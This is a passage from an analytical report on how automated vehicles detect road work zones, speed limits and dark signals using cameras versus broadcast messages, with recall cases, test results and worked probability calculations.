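The Phoenix events look the easiest to prevent with a message. The work zones were planned, so somebody had a record of them before the cars arrived, and the message would only have had to identify the closed ramp and its hours. The arrow-board data from Iowa and Colorado suggest that such hours are often wrong, but a robotaxi that avoids a ramp that is still open usually loses only a few minutes. The opposite error is more serious, because a car that relies on an out-of-date record may take a ramp that a crew has closed early.

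Messages between Waymo's own cars might also have prevented some of the events. Five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Waymo's account does not give the times or exact places, but if several cars entered the same work zone, a report from the first could have kept the others away. All the cars ran similar software, so if one mishandled a closure, the next was likely to do the same.

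### After the software update

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. The update addresses both faults by improving the recognition of freeway work zones and giving them higher priority over other hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and improves its response to emergency vehicles there.

Waymo also made operational changes meant to identify planned work zones that a car might enter, and to let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one. Using advance information about planned zones would count as communication if the cars receive it as an update, but Waymo's account does not give the information's source. The remedy therefore seems to combine better vision, planning and information, so it would be hard to attribute any later improvement to just one of them.

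Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, according to its report to the regulator, but passengers seem to have waited longer. *Waymo is bringing freeway routes back, starting with Phoenix* (Alvarez, 2026) reported on July 30 that the company had just begun restoring freeway routes to its public service, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow. Waymo said in a statement in Gizmodo's *Waymo returns to freeways after recall* that the return would include areas with construction. Driving there again will test the update, but the result will be hard to judge unless Waymo publishes how many work zones its cars pass as well as how many they enter.

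An earlier Waymo recall is a reason not to treat an installed update as a proven fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. A stop arm works like a stop sign that appears for less than a minute. Waymo had finished updating its software by November 17, 2025, before it filed the recall.

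On November 6, 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update therefore did not end the problem, but the cars may still have improved. Almost a year had passed since the update, and in that time the cars may have met many more buses and schools may have become more alert to violations.

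One of these incidents also shows that remote staff can make a mistake even when the car's software has apparently flagged the right issue. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, counted six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop.

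### Why a recall does not give a failure rate

Thirteen events among 3,871 vehicles is about one for every 300 vehicles. The miss rate can't be calculated because Waymo's account does not give the number of freeway closures that the cars approached. Thirteen entries would be a failure rate of 1.3% if the cars had approached 1,000 closures during those weeks, or 0.013% if they had approached 100,000. The account lists the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, which means only that every recalled car had the faulty software.

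The number of failures is also uncertain. Waymo restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events", but its account does not describe the others, so the 13 events it lists may not be the total.

Even if 13 were the full count, the events would be weaker evidence than 13 independent failures, because they happened on only three days and several may have involved the same closure. If one unusual work zone had opened a week later, when the cars were no longer on the freeway, a rate based on these events could have been very different.

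The number of known failures also depends on who can observe them. Austin's school district reported the school bus incidents, so Waymo was not the only source of information about them. When a car enters an empty freeway work zone at night, there may be no witness outside the company. A robotaxi company that reviews its recordings carefully could therefore report more failures than a competitor whose cars perform worse. Comparisons with carmakers have the same problem, because carmakers often can't see what happened in a customer's car.

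Recall reports are much better evidence about kinds of failure. The Waymo report shows that a driverless car with cameras and LiDAR can miss a ramp-closure sign on a public road, and that seven cars could pass through a row of cones in one day. It also shows that a planning fault can look like a detection fault from outside. None of the datasets or track tests described earlier would have revealed the planning fault, because they tested only whether the software found the device.

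### A collision near a work zone that had ended

A collision in Austin, Texas, seems to have involved the opposite error, a false detection. Rachel Castignoli of the city's Smart Mobility Office described it at a February 2024 meeting, according to the notes in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving System-Work Zones Technical Peer Exchange* (2024). Work had finished and the lane had reopened, but an automated vehicle tried to avoid the lane as if the work zone were still there, and a collision occurred.

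The notes do not include the company's name, the date, the damage or the reason for the vehicle's behavior. Castignoli described the vehicle's response to the old work zone as a contributing factor. The company reported the collision to NHTSA, and the city was willing to consider sharing its data.

At least three explanations fit this brief account. The vehicle's map or the company's list of closures may have been out of date. The crew may have left cones, signs or temporary lane markings behind, and the cameras may have detected them correctly. Or the software may have misinterpreted an ordinary object as part of a work zone.

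If the cause was an outdated stored or transmitted record, the collision is an example of the main weakness of communication, and a camera view of the open lane should have overruled the record. If the cause was equipment the crew left behind, a current message that the lane was open might have prevented the collision. Unless the cause is known, the case supports neither channel over the other. It does show that falsely detecting a work zone can contribute to a collision.

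Austin already sends robotaxi companies an automatic alert for every high-priority emergency reported to 911, and the companies keep their vehicles at least 300 feet away for an hour. The fixed time limit prevents an old alert from closing a street indefinitely, but it is only a guess at how long an emergency will last. Lane closures need a better rule because crews may finish hours early or late.

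Castignoli also said that automated vehicles in Austin had trouble with people directing traffic. The city responded by requiring more cones and temporary signs where it would previously have used a person. This makes vision-based detection easier without adding electronics, but the city has to pay for the extra equipment and have a crew set it out.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals at major intersections. It affected as many as 130,000 customers, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The videos alone do not show whether the cars failed to detect the unlit signals.

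Waymo gives a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company states that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The outage produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

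A backlog can grow quickly even when most cars need no help. Suppose remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour and the outage produces 450 an hour. After two hours, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one has to wait an hour for an answer. If each car blocks a lane while it waits, traffic gets worse, and other cars may then need help too. Stanford CIS, the university's center for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

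The figure of 7,000 successful crossings is useful, but unlike the recall, it covers only successes. It doesn't include how many cars stalled or how long they waited. If 70 cars had stalled at other dark signals, about 1% of attempts would have failed, and if 700 had stalled, about 9% would have. The figure also comes from a company that was defending its performance.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and stresses the risk when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. More staff would shorten a long queue for remote help, but they could not reach a car that has no connection. Some cars may have had one problem or the other, and some both.

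A power cut like this one can also disable both channels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A roadside unit that broadcasts a signal's status often draws power from the same supply as the lamps, so when the supply fails, the lamps go dark and the radio may stop transmitting too. A cellular feed might not have filled the gap, because the outage also affected cellular networks. It is unclear whether any of the dark signals in San Francisco had a roadside radio, so the outage illustrates the risk but is not a recorded failure of both channels.

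Cameras may have an advantage when a signal loses power, because a camera can still detect the unlit signal and a map can confirm that one should be there. Radio silence gives the car much less information. A battery could keep the radio running, since a radio needs far less power than an intersection's lamps. The radio unit could then broadcast that the signal was out of order, provided it had a way to check the lamps.

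Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups. It then began an update to give the cars more information about regional power outages, Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026. With that information, a car could treat a dark signal as part of a wider outage and rely less on remote confirmation. But the update will help only if the information reaches the car before its connection fails.

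The outage also meant that police officers had to direct traffic at some intersections. An officer's gestures are harder for a camera to recognize than a standard sign, and they come with no digital message for a radio to receive. Austin's experience suggests that automated vehicles commonly have difficulty with this.

### Three cars on British roads

Unlike recalls, tests of intelligent speed assistance count both correct and incorrect results. In 2026, Thatcham Research drove three production cars just over 4,500 miles in a little over three weeks and scored them by distance and by event.

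The first two columns of figures below come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, and the last is calculated from them.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event | Average length of a mistake, as a share of the distance between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 17% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 12% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |

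If every mistake begins at a change of limit, the average length of a mistake, as a fraction of the average distance between changes, equals the share of distance with the wrong limit divided by the share of changes missed. For the BMW, this is 1.61 divided by 9.7, or about 17%. If limits changed every 2 km on average, the BMW's mistakes would have averaged about 330 m, the Tesla's about 240 m and the MG's about 680 m.

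The MG missed more changes than the other cars and took longer to correct its mistakes. The Tesla missed more changes than the BMW but seems to have corrected its mistakes sooner, which is why their scores by distance are so close. These lengths are approximate, because a car can also start showing a wrong limit between changes.

Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that when the Tesla displayed the wrong limit, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's errors were much larger. If a car's speed control follows the displayed limit automatically, the car with the fewest errors may therefore not be the safest.

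All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low numbers could have come from real signs at the entrances to private sites, in which case the camera read the sign correctly but the software applied it to the wrong road. Al-Ani, quoted in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026), recommends filtering out limits that a country does not use. This would be a simple improvement, but it would not catch a 30 misread as a 50 in Britain, or as an 80 in a country that uses both limits.

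The results are for systems that combine cameras and maps, not for cameras alone. According to Euro NCAP, the European organization that publishes safety ratings for new cars, the BMW combines mapped limits with live camera images to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs. The published scores do not show whether an error came from a camera that missed the sign, an out-of-date map, or software that chose the wrong one of two conflicting limits.

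Al-Ani found that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and had trouble with LED speed limit signs. Possible remedies for the rural problem include a better map or more reliance on the camera where the map is weak.

The case for communication is stronger for LED signs. Their flicker can make a digit disappear from a camera image, and a stored map cannot contain a limit that changes with traffic. The computer that controls the sign already has the current limit, so a road operator could send it to vehicles without fitting a tag or having a worker enter data. The vehicle would still have to match the limit to the right road and lane, and the operator would have to make sure that the sign and the message always matched.

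The published results do not include the number of speed limit changes each car met, so their precision is uncertain. The gap between the BMW and the MG is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each car met only 100 changes. The same would be true of the 7.7-point gap between the BMW and the Tesla if each car met about 150, which seems very likely over such a distance. The results are harder to extend to other cars, because Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The other 90% could be better or worse.

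### What European approval requires

The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. For approval, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a system to display the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar. The drive is 250 miles long, according to Auto Express.

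The MG's 91.3% would meet the overall requirement, although the published results do not show whether it also reached 80% on each type of road. Thatcham's drive was not an approval test, so the figure is only a rough guide to how the car would do in one.

A car could miss 29% of speed limit changes and still meet the threshold of being right for 90% of the distance, if its mistakes lasted as long as the MG's relative to the distance between changes. It could miss 60% if it corrected its mistakes as quickly as the BMW did. Such a system is unlikely to gain approval, however, because separate tests of individual signs require the car to determine the limit no more than two seconds after passing the sign, or about 63 m at 70 mph. According to Autocar, Thatcham also ignored delays of up to two seconds, so the missed changes in its results were not just slow displays.

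The conditions for approval exclude many of the causes of failure described earlier. Signs must follow national standards and be uncovered and free of significant damage, and the camera must have a clear view of each one for at least a second. The requirement does not apply in blinding sunlight, or in fog, heavy rain or snow that makes signs hard to see. These exclusions are reasonable because the test has to give similar cars similar results, but approval therefore provides little evidence of how well a system reads a dirty sign on a wet night. The system also does not have to account for speed limits that depend on the weather or the time of day.

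The rule does not require a camera. Testers assess the limit that the car displays, regardless of how the car obtained it. A system can use maps or signals from infrastructure, and the section on temporary signs at roadworks also allows real-time information from other vehicles. A carmaker could therefore use communication to meet part of the requirement.

Carmakers must also keep the system reliable for at least 14 years after they build the car. If the system uses a map, they must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. A yearly update is enough for most permanent limits, but a limit that changes the day after an update could stay wrong in the map for almost a year. During that time the car depends on its camera, or on a more frequent data feed if it has one. Owners may choose not to pay for updates after the seventh year, so an older car could perform much worse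 than it did when it was approved.

### Euro NCAP's longer test route

Euro NCAP's ratings did not reveal the problems that Thatcham found. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP had described the speed assistance of both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate". Until 2025, Euro NCAP's road test covered only about 100 km. According to its *On-road driving*, testers now drive each model more than 2,000 km in at least three European countries. They fit the car with extra cameras, radar and LiDAR to establish the correct limit at each point.

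The longer route makes the results much more precise. If the limit changes 50 times on the old 100 km route, as in the example near the start, a car that handles 90% of changes correctly could easily score from about 82% to 98% by chance. Over 2,000 km, with 1,000 changes, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Driving in several countries also tests whether the software can read different countries' sign designs.

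The scoring may also reward accuracy at changes of speed limit. Euro NCAP's draft protocol *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024) offered two points for more than 80% accuracy by distance and another two for more than 80% by event, measured on day and night drives. On Thatcham's figures, all three cars would have earned the distance points, and all but the MG would have earned the event points. Al-Ani favors a minimum of 90% by event, which the BMW barely reached and the Tesla missed by more than seven percentage points.

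## Combining the two channels: calculations and trials

A vehicle can combine its own sensors with messages it receives, much as speed assistance already combines a camera with a map. The benefit depends on how often both channels fail on the same device and on what the software does when they conflict. A few projects have built vehicles that use both channels, but their published results cover whether the equipment worked in much more detail than how many mistakes the combination prevented.

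### Accepting either report or requiring both

Suppose vision misses 5% of devices and messages miss 10%. On stretches of road where no device applies to the vehicle, vision wrongly reports one 2% of the time and messages 3%. These rates are invented to show how the choice of rule for combining the two channels affects the result.

If the failures are independent, a vehicle that accepts a report from either channel misses a device only when both channels miss it:

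0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

A vehicle that requires both reports misses the device whenever at least one channel does:

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145, or 14.5%.

The effect on the false detection rate is the opposite. Accepting either report raises it to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%, while requiring both lowers it to 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 stretches of road, 100 of which have a lane closure.

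| Rule | Closures missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 5 | 198 |
| Messages only | 10 | 297 |
| Either report | 0.5 | 489 |
| Both reports | 14.5 | 6 |

A vehicle that requires both reports misses almost three times as many closures as one with no radio. A vehicle that accepts either report finds nearly every closure but makes about five false detections for each real one, because open stretches are much more common than closures. One report could therefore be enough for the vehicle to slow down gently, while a sudden stop should usually require stronger evidence.

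### Failures that affect both channels

The 0.5% figure is too low if one event can make both channels fail. A truck can hide a sign from the camera and block the radio signal, and a power cut like the one in San Francisco can turn off a traffic signal and its transmitter. An outdated map can also make the software assign both the camera's reading and the message to the wrong road.

If such a common-cause failure affects 1% of devices and the earlier rates apply to the rest, the vehicle that accepts either report misses

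0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%.

Two thirds of these misses come from the common cause. Halving the message miss rate would lower the total only to about 1.25%, while halving the common-cause rate would lower it to 1.0%. This strengthens the case for the backup batteries and second transmitters suggested earlier.

More generally, the share of devices that both channels miss is the share that vision misses multiplied by the share of *those* devices that messages also miss. If vision missed 5% of devices, and messages missed 10% of all devices but 30% of the ones that vision missed, the combined miss rate would again be 1.5%, even without a separate common-cause term. The radio's average reliability is therefore a poor guide to how many of the camera's misses it will catch.

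Like cameras, C-V2X works best with a clear line of sight, as Sun, Wagh and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating C-V2X Performance and Coverage in Work Zones*. The Penn State team measured a range of up to 2,260 m on a clear path but about 500 m in live work zones, where buildings, hills, vegetation and work vehicles blocked the signal. The sites also had few high places for antennas and little access to power.

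Even where many obstacles cut the radio's range to 500 m, a vehicle at 70 mph still gets 16 seconds of notice. The example camera described earlier gives only 2.4 seconds, because it can't recognize a typical sign until the vehicle is about 75 m away. The shorter radio range does add to the cost, since a 10 km work zone would need about ten roadside units instead of three.

### When only some devices are connected

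Now suppose that only 10% of devices are connected and there is no common cause. Vision has to find the other 90% alone, so a vehicle that accepts either report misses

0.05 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.0455, or 4.55%.

That miss rate is only slightly lower than the 5% for vision alone. A slightly better camera would achieve the same reduction on every road, without new roadside equipment. To halve the miss rate to 2.5%, agencies would have to connect about 56% of devices.

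Agencies could do much better by choosing which devices to connect. Suppose half of the camera's misses occur at the most difficult 10% of devices, such as signs beside exit ramps or cones on unlit bends. If agencies connect only those devices, and messages still miss 10% of them, the overall miss rate falls from 5% to 2.75%. This assumes that agencies can identify the difficult places in advance and that the radio works as well there as elsewhere.

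Requiring both reports would be absurd at this stage. The vehicle would reject every unconnected device and miss more than 91% of the total.

### Using one channel to prepare or check the other

The software can treat the two reports differently, for example by using the message as an early cue for the camera. When a message reports a sign 400 m ahead, the software can lower its detection threshold for that location, so that it accepts a fainter image as a sign there than it would elsewhere.

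Suppose a camera misses 50 of every 1,000 signs, and 20 of those 50 score just below the usual detection threshold. If messages arrive for 90% of those 20, lowering the threshold where a message predicts a sign can recover 18 of them, which reduces the miss rate from 5% to 3.2%. This adds few false detections because the threshold stays the same everywhere else. But detection still depends on the camera image, so a message can't recover a sign that a truck hides completely.

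Another option is for the vehicle to act on the message and use the camera to check it. The vehicle slows down when it receives a closure message, then changes lane or resumes its speed depending on what the camera detects. The software may mistake a lack of confirmation for proof that the road is open. If a truck blocks the view or rain obscures the image, the camera provides no evidence either way, so the software should let it override a message only when it has a clear view of the reported location.

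### Weighing the evidence

Software can use Bayes' rule to combine the reports without giving either channel a fixed priority. It starts with the odds of a closure before any report and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each channel. This ratio is the probability of the channel's report if the lane is closed divided by its probability if the lane is open.

With a closure on 1 in 100 stretches, the starting odds are 1 to 99. If both channels report a closure, the updated odds are

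(1 / 99) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.90 / 0.03) ≈ 14.4,

which is a probability of about 94%. The same method gives very different answers for other combinations.

| Evidence | Probability of a closure |
|---|---|
| Camera report, before the vehicle is in radio range | 32% |
| Message, with the site still beyond camera range | 23% |
| Camera report and message | 94% |
| Message, but no closure in a clear camera view | 1.5% |

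The weights should change with the conditions. If rain raises the camera's miss rate from 5% to 50%, its failure to find a closure is much weaker evidence that there is none, and the last probability in the table rises from 1.5% to 13%.

The software also has to allow for unconnected devices. If every closure has a transmitter, the probability of a closure is only 5% when there is a camera report but no message. If only 10% of closures have a transmitter, and false messages are also a tenth as common, the probability is about 30%, almost the same as for the camera report alone.

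Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the channels' errors are independent. Suppose a data feed gets its closure reports from other cars' dashboard cameras. If a crew leaves cones beside an open lane, those cameras and the vehicle's own may all falsely report a closure. The 94% would then be too high, because the software would have counted much the same evidence twice.

Reported positions can also conflict. Narri, Glunt and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for pedestrians that one vehicle can see and another can't. They represent each measurement as a region that should contain the pedestrian, and use these regions to calculate a confidence measure for inconsistent reports. The idea could also apply to cones. If the camera and the message place a cone in regions that don't overlap, at least one report is wrong, and averaging them could give a position where there is no cone.

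### Caution and the cost of needless braking

A simpler approach is to follow the more cautious reading whenever the channels disagree. If the camera reads 65 and the message gives a limit of 45, the vehicle drives at 45. If only one channel reports a closed lane, the vehicle stays out of that lane. Because a report from either channel is enough, this approach prevents many misses but also causes many false detections.

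It isn't always clear which reading is safer to follow. If the camera detects a closure in the right lane of a two-lane road and the message reports one in the left, treating both lanes as closed makes the vehicle stop in traffic. Obeying a false 5 mph limit on a freeway creates a similar danger.

The cost of each mistake can help to set the threshold. If *p* is the probability of a closure, responding is worthwhile when

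*p* > *C*needless / (*C*needless + *C*miss),

where *C*needless is the cost of a needless response and *C*miss the cost of failing to respond to a real closure. If a failure to respond costs 50 times as much as needless gentle slowing, the vehicle should slow down whenever *p* exceeds about 2%. If needless hard braking is as costly as failing to respond, it should brake hard only above 50%.

These thresholds give sensible behavior for the cases in the table. A distant message alone gives a probability of 23%, which is enough for gentle slowing. Both reports together would justify hard braking if the vehicle were already close. When a clear camera view lowers the probability to 1.5%, the vehicle can resume its speed.

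Needless braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. If two cars brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the reduction in speed multiplied by the following driver's reaction time. Suppose a driver follows 47 m behind another vehicle at 70 mph and reacts after 2 seconds. If the vehicle in front slows to 45 mph, the gap shrinks by about 22 m. If it brakes to a stop, the driver hits it, because avoiding a collision would require a gap of 63 m.

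An early message is useful partly because it lets a vehicle slow gently, even when the camera would eventually have detected the device. Slowing from 70 to 45 mph at a mild 1 m/s² takes about 290 m, well within the radio range that Sun and colleagues measured in work zones. A vehicle that first recognizes the sign at 75 m has to brake almost four times as hard to be at 45 mph when it reaches the sign.

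### A cone that moves after its last report

Suppose a connected cone reports its position at the edge of a closed lane. A car then knocks it 3 m sideways into the open lane, and its new position hasn't yet reached an approaching vehicle. The designs above each handle this differently.

If the message serves only as a cue and the software still searches the whole image, the camera has its normal chance of finding the cone. Searching only around the reported position would save computing time but could miss the cone.

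If software compares the message with the camera image, it finds no cone at the reported position and an unexpected one 3 m away. Software that accepts only matches within 1 m will treat the reported cone and the detected cone as two different cones. A sideways limit of 4 m would let it recognize them as one cone that has moved. Cones in a highway taper stand about 17 m apart along the road, so the wider limit shouldn't cause much confusion with neighboring cones there.

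With weighted evidence, a message should count for less as it gets older. If a cone has a 1% chance of moving in any minute, the probability that it is still in place is 95% after five minutes but only 55% after an hour. To calculate this, the software needs the time when the position was last measured. The time when a server last sent the message isn't enough, because the server may keep repeating an old position.

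The cautious rule keeps the vehicle away from both a cone's old position and its new one. This does little harm if there is still room to pass, but otherwise the vehicle stops for a cone that is no longer there.

When a cone is in clear view, the vehicle should usually take the cone's position from the camera, because the camera measures where the cone is now relative to the vehicle. The message is more useful for things not yet in the camera's view, such as a closure around a bend, and for details that cones don't show, such as the hours of a speed limit.

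Some systems switch between sources instead of weighing them. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that follows a map, the lane lines or the work zone boundary, depending on the situation. The rules are easy to inspect, but the vehicle goes wrong if the software picks the wrong source. For example, a car following a map made before the cone moved would keep to the old path until it switched to another source.

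The paper's alternative is a single network that predicts lane lines, work zone boundaries and a path together. On 211 simulated routes, the camera-only version had a driving score of 63.0, and the version with both a camera and LiDAR had 64.4, so adding LiDAR helped little in this test. Neither version received messages about the work zone, so the comparison doesn't show how much a source outside the car would add.

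### Sign recognition with radio posts in Spain

An early attempt to combine the two channels addressed signs that belong to another road. In *Complete Vision-Based Traffic Sign Recognition Supported by an I2V Communication System*, García-Garrido, Ocaña and colleagues (2012) fitted a Citroën C4 with two cameras and a radio receiver. The signs carried the transmitters described earlier, which broadcast each sign's position and road name.

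The two cameras measure the distance to a sign, and satellite positioning gives the car's location. From these, the software can calculate where the sign stands and match it to a transmitter. The road name in the transmitter's message then shows whether the sign applies to the main road or to an exit lane beside it. This design suits the strengths of each channel by using the cameras to find the sign and the message to check its relevance.

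The researchers tested the vision part on recordings from 80 km of road. They report that it detected more than 95% of signs on average and recognized around 93% of those. The table combines detection and recognition.

| Signs | On the route | Detected | Detected and recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular, day | 143 | 136 | 127 (89%) |
| Circular, night | 64 | 61 | 49 (77%) |
| Triangular, day | 87 | 86 | 84 (97%) |
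| Triangular, night | 46 | 44 | 44 (96%) |

Overall, the system recognized 304 of 340 signs, or 89%. It did worst at night on circular signs, which include speed limits, and failed to recognize almost one in four of them. The detection step also produced 84 false candidates, and the recognition step rejected 73 of them.

Messages could have helped most with those circular signs. If every one had carried a transmitter, and messages had independently missed 10% of the signs, accepting a report from either the camera or the radio would have cut the misses at night from 23% to about 2%. But the researchers tested the camera and the radio separately. They didn't report how many signs the combination recovered, or how many signs from other roads it correctly discarded.

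In the radio test, a car at 60 km/h received nearly every message when one transmitter was switched on. With two or three, reception sometimes fell to 80%. With four, it fell to 20% and sometimes to nothing, because the receiver's memory filled up and it stopped processing messages. The researchers then reduced the message rate from five a second to two or three.

This failure would have been most likely at a complicated junction with many signs, where the camera most needed help telling roads apart. García-Garrido and colleagues concluded that equipping every sign was neither technically nor economically viable. They proposed placing a few transmitters at junctions and ramps, each describing all the signs nearby. That would reduce the number of messages and put the equipment where it is most useful, although one broken transmitter would then cut off information about several signs. Modern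 receivers can handle far more data, so the exact loss rates matter less now than the general risk of losing messages where many signs transmit at once.

### A motion sensor on a flagger's sign

Researchers at Virginia Tech added communication to a device that their vehicle's vision had trouble reading. They used a $7.5 million federal grant to build a Level 4 vehicle that could deal with difficult encounters, including those with police officers and road workers, according to VTTI's *Project Overview*. They demonstrated it in October 2023 on the I-395 Express Lanes in Northern Virginia, according to Virginia Tech's *Autonomous driving tested with real-world scenarios* (2023).

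The team staged a traffic incident with a path of cones and a flagger, who held a pole with a sign reading "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other. The flagger's vest sent a message that identified the wearer and gave the vehicle a position to look at. The vehicle then tried to read the sign with its own sensors, but its accuracy varied, according to notes from the U.S. Department of Transportation meeting where Austin described its work zone collision. The researchers therefore put a motion sensor on the pole to distinguish "stop" from "slow" and added its reading to the vest's message.

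The first version used the message only to cue the vision system. The second also sent the sign's meaning, so the vehicle no longer depended on reading the words in poor light. But if the sensor lost track of its orientation, it could report "slow" while the flagger showed "stop", and the vehicle would have to choose between the sensor's message and what its vision system read. The cautious choice is to treat the sign as "stop", since waiting briefly at a "slow" sign does much less harm than driving past a "stop" sign.

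The notes don't include how often vision misread the sign, or the error rate with the motion sensor. The demonstration avoided several problems of real roadworks because it took place on a closed road with only two or three people in the work zone, all wearing connected vests. The Virginia Tech team told the meeting that the project did not represent what deployment in public traffic would take, and that other automated vehicles might not respond to the vest's message even if they received it.

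### Pennsylvania's tests with and without C-V2X

The most carefully planned comparison is in Pennsylvania, whose transportation department, PennDOT, received a federal grant of $8,409,444. PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project* describes three measures for helping automated vehicles through work zones: connecting cones, workers and vehicles by radio; giving the car a detailed, up-to-date map; and applying special coatings to devices and road markings so that sensors could detect them more easily.

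Carnegie Mellon University supplied the automated car, and Penn State mapped each work zone using a van with cameras and LiDAR. The paint company PPG provided coatings that improve vision-based detection without sending any information, which makes them a useful alternative to the radio equipment.

*Testing Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (Beers, Rasbach and Petrie, 2022) describes a plan to test 16 conditions, covering every combination of map or no map, radio or no radio, coatings or no coatings, and day or night. Because the plan tests the three measures separately as well as together, the results can show how much each one helps and whether the radio still adds anything once the car has a good map.

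The plan covered 19 work zone layouts on a test track. One run of each layout in each condition would make 304 runs, half of them with the radio. If the radio cut the share of runs needing human intervention from 20% to 10%, the trial would have about a 70% chance of detecting the improvement. That is reasonable for a first trial, but 304 runs are too few to measure rare failures.

The team planned to test generally in fair weather, with rain or fog only if time and money allowed, although the extra equipment should matter most in harder conditions. It also didn't expect to test the coatings in simulation, because it had no model of how sensors respond to them.

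Before moving on to public roads, the team had to complete a successful run of each relevant layout in all 16 conditions, including those without a map, radio or coatings. If it repeated failed runs until they succeeded, the final record would show success in every condition, whether or not the map, radio or coatings helped. The useful figures would be the number of attempts and interventions needed for each success.

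The map also depends on the radio, because under the plan the car downloads its map through a roadside unit. If a truck or hill blocks that link, the car may lose both. The car could also use a mobile network, and without an updated map it was expected to manage or hand over to its safety driver. If a cone was moved, the map would be wrong until the van drove through again, unless the cone reported its new position.

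U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes track tests in which the car drove through two layouts, each with and without C-V2X. One layout shifted traffic across two lanes around a closure. In the other, a temporary signal let the two directions of traffic take turns on a shared section. The account doesn't give the number of runs, interventions or errors with or without C-V2X.

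Penn State's team told the 2024 meeting that it could not rely on signs in and around the work zone, particularly at night and in bad weather, when it relied more heavily on the detailed map and C-V2X. This practical experience is useful and is consistent with the García-Garrido results for circular signs at night. But it shows which sources the team chose to trust, and without error rates it doesn't show how much better the car drove as a result, or whether the map or C-V2X was responsible.

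Later publications don't fill this gap. Sahu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Safe Operation of Autonomous Vehicles in Work Zones*, tested more than 20 Pennsylvania layouts in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The abstract cites video demonstrations as evidence that safe driving in work zones is feasible, but it doesn't compare runs with and without messages. The project's wiki, *Project activity by topic*, lists the results for the vehicle, the coatings and C-V2X under "To be added".

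Team members were due to present their lessons at a conference in July 2024, according to TRB's *ADS Demonstration* (2024). An older version of PennDOT's project page also lists a "Final Report" among the planning documents. The project's other public accounts include no figures from it, so the benefit of C-V2X in these tests cannot yet be quantified.

The wiki describes labels that record whether each run had a map, communication and coatings, so an independent researcher with the complete raw data could still answer the question by comparing these conditions directly. According to the federal account, the data will stay public for at least five years.

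### Measuring safety and making a fair comparison

These trials tested detection, radio reception or the ability to complete a drive. None measured whether combining the channels reduces crashes or injuries. The Pennsylvania trial came closest, because its success criteria included passing through the work zone safely without manual intervention. An intervention is a reasonable warning sign, but a cautious safety driver may take over when the car would have managed alone.

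iMOVE Australia's *CHAD Work Package 2 C ITS and AV integration and benefit evaluation* (2023), which set out to explore the safety benefits of messages for automated vehicles, assumed that the messages would be trustworthy. That is a large assumption, given how often reported work zones did not match active arrow boards. A benefit calculated this way is closer to an upper limit than to what a vehicle would get from current agency data.

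Deaths are too rare to use as the measure in a trial. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu and colleagues cite a federal figure of about one work zone death per 4 billion vehicle-miles in the United States. At that rate, a test fleet would have to drive about 12 billion miles to expect three deaths. Researchers need to measure more frequent events, such as entering a closed lane, passing too close to a cone, braking hard without reason or needing a person to intervene. They would then have to show that these events are related to crashes.

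For detection alone, a fair comparison could use one vehicle that records both channels on every approach. Researchers could then apply each combining rule to the same recordings, so differences in weather or traffic would not favor one rule. They would need an independent record of every device, including unconnected, moved and leftover ones, and should count the devices that both channels missed. They should also include plenty of open road, because a test with only closures can't measure false detections.

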